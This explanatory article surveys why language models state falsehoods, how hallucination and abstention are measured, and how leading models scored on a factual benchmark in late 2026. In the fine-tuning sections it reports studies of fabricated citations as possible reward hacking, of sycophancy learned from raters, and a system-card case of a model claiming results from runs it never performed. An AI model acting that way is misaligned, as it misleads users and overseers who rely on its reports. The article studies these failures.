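# Factual reliability of generative language models in high-stakes uses

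## What does it mean for a language model to be factually reliable?

A language model is factually reliable to the extent that people can depend on what it states as fact. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply; the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People now ask these chatbots questions they would once have asked a lawyer or a pharmacist, and the wrong answers are usually written as fluently as the right ones.

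Developers make a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. After each prediction, the training software compares the guess with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable next time. The model learns many facts this way because they help it predict. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can more easily complete a sentence about the French capital. But statements in the text aren't labeled true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stresses that without such labels the model is given only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern.

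Fine-tuning, or post-training, is any later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and on the ratings of people who compare its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Fine-tuning can train a model to respond "I don't know." According to OpenAI, fine-tuning should remove the false statements that remain after pretraining, but it only partly succeeds because the usual tests reward guessing.

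A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is commonly called a hallucination. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. It gave three different titles, all wrong, and then three different wrong dates for his birthday. Such errors are troublesome because a plausible answer, unlike a garbled one, gives the reader no reason to check it.

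Companies have used the word "hallucination" in narrower ways. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study of AI legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that two executives at the publisher Thomson Reuters used it differently. One appeared to reserve it for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while the other applied it to any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. A rival publisher, LexisNexis, promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. The researchers point out that, by this definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

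### Truth, groundedness and abstention

One of the Stanford study's own examples helps to pull these ideas apart. Suppose someone asks whether the United States Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, in 2015, that it does. Here are four answers a model might give, adapted from Magesh and colleagues:

| Answer | Is it true? | Does the source support it? |
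|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Yes | Yes |
| No, there is no such right | No | It cites none |
| "I cannot answer that question" | It makes no claim | It cites none |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Yes | No; *Miranda* is about police questioning |

The last answer states the law correctly, but a lawyer who copied its citation into a brief would be citing a case that doesn't support the point. The answer fails on groundedness, which is whether the source given for a statement supports it. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination. That is reasonable, because the answer falsely implies that *Miranda* settles the question. They classify a correct answer with no citation as incomplete, since it contains nothing false.

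An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. Lexis+ AI, one of the tools in the study, answered a question about abortion law by relying on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that still stood. The answer repeated that decision's description of the "undue burden" standard from an earlier case, *Casey*, but it was wrong because the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Computer scientists often call an answer grounded if it keeps to the documents supplied to the system, even when those are the wrong documents. Magesh and colleagues also require that the documents be the law that governs the question. A vendor who advertises "grounded" answers may mean only the weaker sense.

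The third answer in the table is an abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". It is a poor response here because the question has a well-known answer, which the user doesn't get. But when asked for Kalai's birthday, the chatbot could have done no better than abstain. OpenAI considers errors worse than abstentions and illustrates the difference with two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Comparing only correct answers would favor o4-mini by two points, though it made nearly three times as many errors. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong slightly more often than right when it answered, so a model's willingness to abstain does not by itself make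 its remaining answers trustworthy.

### Capability and reliability

The two models tested on SimpleQA were about equally capable, if capability means what a model can do at its best. They differed in reliability, which covers how often a model errs, how predictably it errs, and whether it gives the same answer when asked again. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) complained in *AA-Omniscience* that existing tests mostly measure general capability, while dependable use also requires models to be factually accurate and to recognise the gaps in their knowledge.

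Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have long treated reliability as separate from performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as answering questions. The paper divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means only that any failures stay within tolerable limits.

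Two models with the same average score can differ in consistency. To measure consistency, the researchers run each task several times, record the share of successes, *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² across tasks. A task on which the model always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two models both get 80% of questions right. If one always gets the same 80 questions in a hundred right and the same 20 wrong, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its consistency is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36.

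Which model is better depends on the user. The consistent model's weak spots stay the same, so people can learn to avoid them, but repeating a question will not expose or correct its errors. With the erratic model, a user who asked five times and took the majority answer would be right about 94% of the time, provided the errors were independent. Repetition would also have exposed the invented birthdays, since at most one of three different dates can be correct.

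Rewording a question tests something different from repeating it. A model is *robust* in this sense if it gives the same answer to a question about paracetamol when the question uses the drug's American name, acetaminophen. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which studies how models behave in risky situations rather than what they know, borrows the same distinction from psychological testing. It calls steadiness across repeated runs of one prompt "sampling stability" and steadiness when irrelevant details change "perturbation stability". A model could do well on one and badly on the other.

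A model is predictable to the extent that people can tell its good answers from its bad ones before relying on them. Part of this is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. But a model that attached "70% sure" to every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and its user still could not tell which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher when the model succeeds than when it fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that a confidence score should reflect the soundness of the steps that led to the answer as well as the answer itself.

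Rabanser and colleagues argue that language models do not necessarily become more reliable as they become more capable. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of agent tasks, and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. All of those models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and carrying out tasks with software is different from answering factual questions, so the result is weak evidence of how far today's chatbots can be trusted on facts. It does show that capability can rise a good deal while reliability barely improves. The two cannot be wholly independent, since a model that got everything right would also be perfectly consistent. But OpenAI expects that no model will ever answer every real-world question correctly, because some have no answer that anyone could determine, and an imperfect model can improve in capability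 without improving as much in reliability.

### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when one wrong answer can cause serious harm and people may not notice it in time. This depends on how much harm the error would do, how likely someone is to catch it, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

Two errors can each be one wrong number in a fluent sentence, and count equally on a test that tallies right and wrong answers, yet differ greatly in the harm they cause. Suppose a model dates a film to 1974 when it came out in 1975. Someone might lose a point in a quiz, and a quick search would correct the mistake. Now suppose a parent asks how much medicine to give a child, and the model gives ten times the right dose. The parent doesn't know the right dose, so the wrong number looks just as plausible, and a correction an hour later may come too late to prevent harm.

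The stakes depend on how an answer is used, not just on its subject. The same wrong dose is less dangerous in a hospital where a pharmacist checks each prescription against a reference, and a film's date can matter a great deal in a copyright suit that depends on it. Errors from official-sounding sources are more dangerous because people act on them. Rabanser and colleagues list, among other failures, a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

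Rabanser and colleagues assess harm in general with a classical formula from risk analysis, the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. Checking answers reduces that probability. If a model errs once in a hundred answers and a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, one answer in a thousand gets through wrong, and a service that handles a million questions passes on a thousand errors. This calculation probably understates the harm, because the errors a reviewer misses are likely to be the ones that look most like correct answers. Magesh and colleagues make this argument about citations. An invented case is fairly easy to expose, since a search for it finds nothing. A real case that fails to support the claim is harder to catch, because the reader has to open it, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with what the model wrote. For that reason, they consider such errors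 potentially more dangerous than fabrication.

Averages can also hide rare but catastrophic failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes failures among AI agents as mostly benign, with a few that are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average. They cite a very different standard from aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

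### The puzzle of late 2026

Language models can now prove theorems that had long defeated mathematicians, but one of the best-informed models still tends to guess when it does not know a fact. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Three days earlier, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a report from an independent testing firm, had given results for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly on the firm's test of factual knowledge, yet GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting.

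Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate over only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, and on the rest it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. The 59% is therefore not the share of all the model's answers that were false, and a model that answers most questions correctly can still have a high rate.

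The two achievements also went through very different checks. Alpöge published the proof as some 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no errors. Capability was enough, however many false starts there were, because the software would have rejected a wrong proof. When someone asks a chatbot for the dose of a drug, no such test is applied to the answer, so they have to look the number up elsewhere to find out whether it is right.

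## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Pretraining makes language models good at producing plausible text, whether or not it is true, and most of the tests that developers use afterwards reward a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed this explanation in September 2025, in the technical paper behind OpenAI's summary. They support the pretraining part with a mathematical proof, which holds if its assumptions do, but there is less evidence for their argument about incentives in fine-tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which added an experiment on four commercial models.

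### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The proof links writing true statements to recognizing them. A model that reliably wrote people's correct birthdays would have to give the correct dates higher probabilities than the wrong ones, and anyone could then use those probabilities to tell true birthday claims from false ones. So if a model's probabilities can't separate true claims from false ones, the model will also write false claims.

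To measure the sorting, the researchers define a test, Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements from the training text. The other half are errors, and every possible error is equally likely to appear. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. The researchers treat the model as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejecting it otherwise. They then prove that

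err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error;
- err_iiv is the model's rate of wrong verdicts on the Is-It-Valid test;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all the plausible ones;
- δ (delta) is the gap between two totals for the texts the model accepts: the probability the model gives them, and the share of the training distribution they make up.

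A model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging items on the test, minus two corrections that are usually small.

The factor of two follows from the two ways the model can misclassify a statement. Suppose it accepts an error. Errors make up half the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. The model accepts only texts to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates this error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test. Now suppose it rejects valid statements that make up some share of the training text. Texts that it rejects must then make up about the same share of its output, within δ. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one the model rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

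The bound can be very tight. Suppose a model's training data doesn't include one person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364 set by the 364 wrong dates, so the model classifies every date as false. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365, or 99.726%.

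The model could have avoided the error by answering "I don't know". A model that gave this reply to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because most training text is not an admission of ignorance. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions, and training keeps making such improvements where it can. δ is the slope of the training error with respect to that rescaling. It is a weak measure of calibration, since it tests for a match at a single threshold and not at every level of confidence.

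The proof assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, so bad data cannot be the whole explanation. It also does not depend on the model producing one word at a time. OpenAI presents the result as applying to any model fitted to the overall pattern of a language, whatever its internal design.

### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. They also rarely get national capitals wrong, because the text mentions them often. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, and the text may mention it only once, in an obituary. The researchers measure how common such facts are in the training text with the singleton rate, *sr*, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Examples that answer "I don't know" do not count as stating the fact.

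The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often new statements will concern facts missing from a model's training text. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The next bird then has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are singletons, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in that text.

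For those people the model has nothing to go on. The proof treats the true date as if someone had picked it at random after training ended, which is legitimate because nothing in the training could have depended on it. On average the model's verdicts about these dates are then no better than coin flips. The factor of two turns this 50% failure rate into an error rate of nearly 100% on the unseen birthdays, and so into about *sr* overall. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

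err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *c* is a question, |E_c| is its number of possible wrong answers, and "min" means the smallest such number across all questions. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the correct answer and "I don't know". *N* is the number of training examples, and ln *N* is its natural logarithm. The term with *N* allows for chance in which examples the training text contains.

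Take 10 million training examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 0.20, and 364 wrong dates per person. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The natural logarithm of 10 million is about 16.1 and its square root about 3,162, so the third term is about 131.7/3,162, or 0.042. That leaves

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.042 − δ ≈ 0.153 − δ

If δ is close to zero, the pretrained model will give a false date in at least 15% of its responses. OpenAI simplifies this kind of result to a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

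The rule of thumb works only with a lot of data. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.90 and the bound is −0.71 − δ. An error rate can't be negative, so a negative bound gives no information. At a singleton rate of 0.20, the bound becomes positive only above about 330,000 examples, and with a billion it reaches about 0.19 − δ. The same theorem also shows that some perfectly calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about *sr*. For the 10 million birthdays, that model's error rate is at most 0.204. So the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts.

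The theorem is useful mainly as a guide to where errors will cluster. A rare drug interaction known from a single case report is more like the birthday in the obituary than the capital of France, so a model is more likely to get it wrong. These figures don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong, because the theorem assumes that facts are random and unrelated, and that people ask about each one as often as the training text mentions it. Doctors and lawyers don't choose their questions that way, and many of the facts they need are partly predictable. Drugs of the same class, for example, tend to have similar side effects. The theorem also describes a model straight after pretraining, which is not what the public uses.

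### Copied errors and weak models

Real training text is not perfect, as assumed above, but contains many falsehoods, and pretrained models reproduce some of them. OpenAI cites earlier studies of models repeating common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and one on corrupted training data in medicine. Unlike an invented birthday, a copied error is a claim the model learned because people repeat it, so the model may give the same wrong answer every time. Fine-tuning does seem to help with copied errors, and according to OpenAI's paper it reduces certain misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

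A model can also fail on a question whose answer follows a simple rule, because the model is poorly suited to the task. In 2025, researchers asked several chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, which can be found by counting, without having read it anywhere. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and other chatbots did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. Part of the difficulty is that models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

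The limit is easy to prove for trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. Such a model might have to complete the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It chooses based only on the words "out of", which are the same in both sentences. If the two sentences come up equally often, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

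Newer models have overcome many weaknesses of this kind, but they cannot overcome all of them, because some questions have a definite answer that no feasible computation will find. The paper's example is a request to decrypt a message without the key. If the encryption is secure, any decryption a calibrated model gives will nearly always be wrong. Unusual phrasing also causes errors. For example, a model may say that a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers if its training data contained few examples of that riddle.

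### Why guessing pays

Fine-tuning could remove many of these errors by training the model to abstain when it lacks the fact. Several methods reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think so much of it remains because developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

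When a test gives one point for a correct response and zero for a wrong response or an abstention, abstaining is never the best choice. Every question has at least one correct response and a finite number of plausible ones, so even if a test-taker has no idea which is correct, at least one must have some chance of being correct. Giving that response has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guessed at 10,000 birthdays it had never seen would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it would rank above a model that always abstained. The same argument applies to a model that can search the web, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

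The OpenAI paper examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded responses as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark each response out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to responses that don't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair responses with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer.

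The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers, using a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is *q* − (1 − *q*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. So the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table applies this to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

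| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. For a drug dose, someone might want 99% confidence, and the formula would then deduct 99 points for a wrong answer. No benchmark can fit every use, so the researchers propose stating the penalty in the question itself, an approach they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess freely in a quiz and hold back where errors would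 do more harm, and the same benchmark could test it at several thresholds. The 2025 paper calls this ability "behavioral calibration". It requires a model only to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, not to report a percentage.

Their experiment in *Nature* used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They applied a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy alone would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

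The models without the safeguard abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The reposted article by Kalai and colleagues reports that at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question. These were leading models around the end of 2025, and they had been told the exact penalty for a mistake.

The experiment shows that a scoring rule can change which method looks best, but not that developers would train more reliable models if the benchmarks changed. That claim is the weakest part of the incentive account. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. It also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though that model's frequent abstentions left it slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, which suggests that accuracy scores alone don't determine what the company releases.

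### What fine-tuning does to confidence and knowledge

Like benchmarks, human raters can favor confident answers to some extent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to agree with a user who is wrong. Developers also use language models as graders, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these tend to favor longer responses even when the responses contain errors. If training rewards length and confidence over accuracy, it will push a model towards detailed fabrication.

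The GPT-4 technical report of 2023 found that fine-tuning made the model's confidence less reliable. It compared the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning but noticeably less well afterwards. The result concerns one model, now several generations old, on questions where it only had to choose one of four answers.

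Fine-tuning need not preserve a pretrained model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues write that a model which doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, but their measure, δ, concerns the match between the model's output and its training text. A model that abstains where the training text would have given a date departs from that text and is more reliable for it. Users need a different kind of calibration, in which the model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right. Fine-tuning reduced this kind of calibration in GPT-4 on questions that gave it no opportunity to abstain, so it gained nothing in return.

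Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to teach a model new facts. According to the OpenAI paper, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that simple fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them. One possible reason is that training a model to state facts it didn't already know teaches it to answer other questions without knowing the answer.

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal, Prasath S et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers documenting a software library called Lamini. On test questions that closely resembled the training ones, the model answered correctly about 80% of the time, although nearly half of those answers included extra details. A business that checked only questions like these might have thought the model had learned the library.

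The researchers then tested 39 names of functions and parameters from the documentation, in stages. The purpose was obvious from 23 of the names, such as "cancel_job", but not from the other 16. The model could describe 20 of the 23 self-explanatory ones but only 3 of the 16 others. When asked which function would do a given job, it named none of those 3. The study reports this result as "0% retrieval" for new entities with uncommon names, but the figure is based on only three items. The model named 9 of the self-explanatory ones when asked which function to use, but when it had to pick each from a list of similar invented names, it got only 1 right. It seems to have inferred what functions did from their names.

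This is weak evidence about current models. Llama-2-7B is very small by today's standards, the training set was tiny, and the method adjusted only about 1% of the model's parameters. This setup was chosen because an ordinary company might use something similar. For such a company, the percentages are probably less reliable than the lesson about testing, which is that a model can answer familiar questions about new material well and still fail when asked about it from another direction.

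*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came closest to testing the incentive account directly. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. A fabricated citation fits this definition because it looks as good as a real one to any grader who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to openly available models at different stages of training. Some questions called for well-known works and some for obscure ones. Others had no correct citation, so any source a model offered would be invented.

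Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the pretrained versions to 56.7% in the fine-tuned ones. Across fifteen versions, explicitly asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 41.5 percentage points more in the fine-tuned versions than in the pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer produced a smaller rise, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Naboulsi also trained a simple grader that used only the surface features of citations, not whether the works existed. It rated the fine-tuned models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

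But the study's more specific preregistered prediction, that the increase would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, failed. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The increase could also come from instruction-following, which fine-tuning trains too. A pretrained model may ignore a request for sources, whereas an assistant tries to supply them and will invent some if it has none. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changed with it. The percentages may be somewhat high, because the automatic checker sometimes failed to confirm real works. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

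### Training models to abstain

Some researchers have begun to reward models for abstaining, though for short factual answers and not for citations. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for saying "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. Across several models and sets of questions, the size of the abstention reward controlled the balance between accuracy and hallucination, as the theory predicts. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model that maximizes its reward should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) cites several other methods with the same aim, including TruthRL and Abstain-R1, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also addresses the problem. Models can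 clearly be trained to abstain, but it is harder to train them to abstain on the questions they would have got wrong and still answer the rest.

There is evidence that language models have internal signs of which answers are doubtful. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, who found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and able to assess their own answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running the game. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. At those words, the translation described an experiment that the model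 had never run and was making up. Such translations can be wrong, and this is a single case, but if this one is right, the model made the false statement despite having the information that it was false.

More capable models do not necessarily abstain more often. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, without web access, and found that it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57. This was slightly lower than Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

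Whether this was a step backwards depends on how much harm an error does. The net score hardly moved, so the newer model must have added about as many wrong answers as right ones. Net scoring subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and by that standard the two models were about equally good. If each wrong answer had subtracted three points, the newer model would have lost about two points for every extra correct answer. The change is harmless for someone settling a bet, but a pharmacist would probably rather get no answer from the older model, at least on the questions where the two differ.

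### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat the truth as a function that assigns the correct output to each input, and count any mismatch between that function and the model as a hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarizes their result as a proof that no model can match this function on every possible input. If so, developers can manage hallucination and warn people about it but can't eliminate it.

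The OpenAI paper argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been through pretraining. It describes a system that never hallucinates because it uses stored correct answers for a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for well-formed sums, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system has a very large δ, so the lower bound on errors doesn't apply to it.

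The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they treat "I don't know" differently. Xu's framework counts it as a failure because it doesn't match the correct output, while OpenAI counts it as a valid response. Xu and colleagues have shown that no model can answer everything correctly, which OpenAI also believes. Xu's result leaves open whether a model must state falsehoods, which is the more important question in high-stakes uses.

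Definitions also matter in Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the 2024 paper's framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. "Must hallucinate" is then a much milder claim than it appears, because a model that never said anything new would be of little use. The 2025 theorems mostly avoid this objection, since their set of errors can be limited to plausible falsehoods.

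OpenAI's imaginary system shows that a model can avoid hallucination, but it would answer "I don't know" to almost any question from a doctor or a lawyer. Other theoretical work suggests that this trade-off is hard to avoid. The OpenAI paper cites results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, who showed that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

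The sacrifice need not be as large as in the imaginary system, because recognizing that an answer is doubtful can be much easier than finding the right one. OpenAI observes that a model that has learned no Māori can correctly decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to determine which questions it can answer. Today's models face the same difficulty with most professional questions. They have learned a great deal of law and medicine, and have to distinguish a well-supported answer from one that only resembles it.

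## How is factual accuracy measured, and what can a score prove?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. It can show whether a model recognizes when its answers are doubtful only if it records declining to answer separately from answering wrongly. AA-Omniscience, the test on which GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, records the two separately. Its questions are closed-book, so the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a search tool or documents.

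### How AA-Omniscience works

At its launch in November 2025, AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. The researchers used GPT-5 to draft questions from authoritative sources, then revise or discard the bad ones. A question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law has many right answers, so the revised version specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. GPT-5 discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer is a fact about a web page rather than Python. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard.

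The model is instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model, the grader, compares each response with a reference answer and marks it as correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain is an abstention.

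If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the three measures are

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100·(c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Only the hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

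Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original questions with version 1.1 in October. By then, models answered some questions so reliably that those questions no longer separated one model from another. The firm removed these saturated questions and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's methodology page. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so a minority of models must have lost much more than the rest. The firm warns against comparing scores directly across the two versions.

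### The leading models in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, leads the test with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis. The 12-point gap implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It abstained or was partly correct on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, though it could be from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, has a rate of 4%.

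The best models have improved greatly in a year. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36%. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 1.1 with 48, and Fable 5.2 has since scored 19 points higher. The new questions cannot explain the rise, because they lowered most scores.

Nearly all of this improvement came from broader knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 31% of the questions wrongly, and Fable 5.2 about 12%. But the older model's hallucination rate works out to about 49%, which is no worse than Fable 5.2's, and Fable 5.2 still guesses more often than not when it lacks an answer. The comparison is rough, because the questions Fable 5.2 could not answer are presumably harder than those the older model could not, and wrong answers to them may be harder to recognize.

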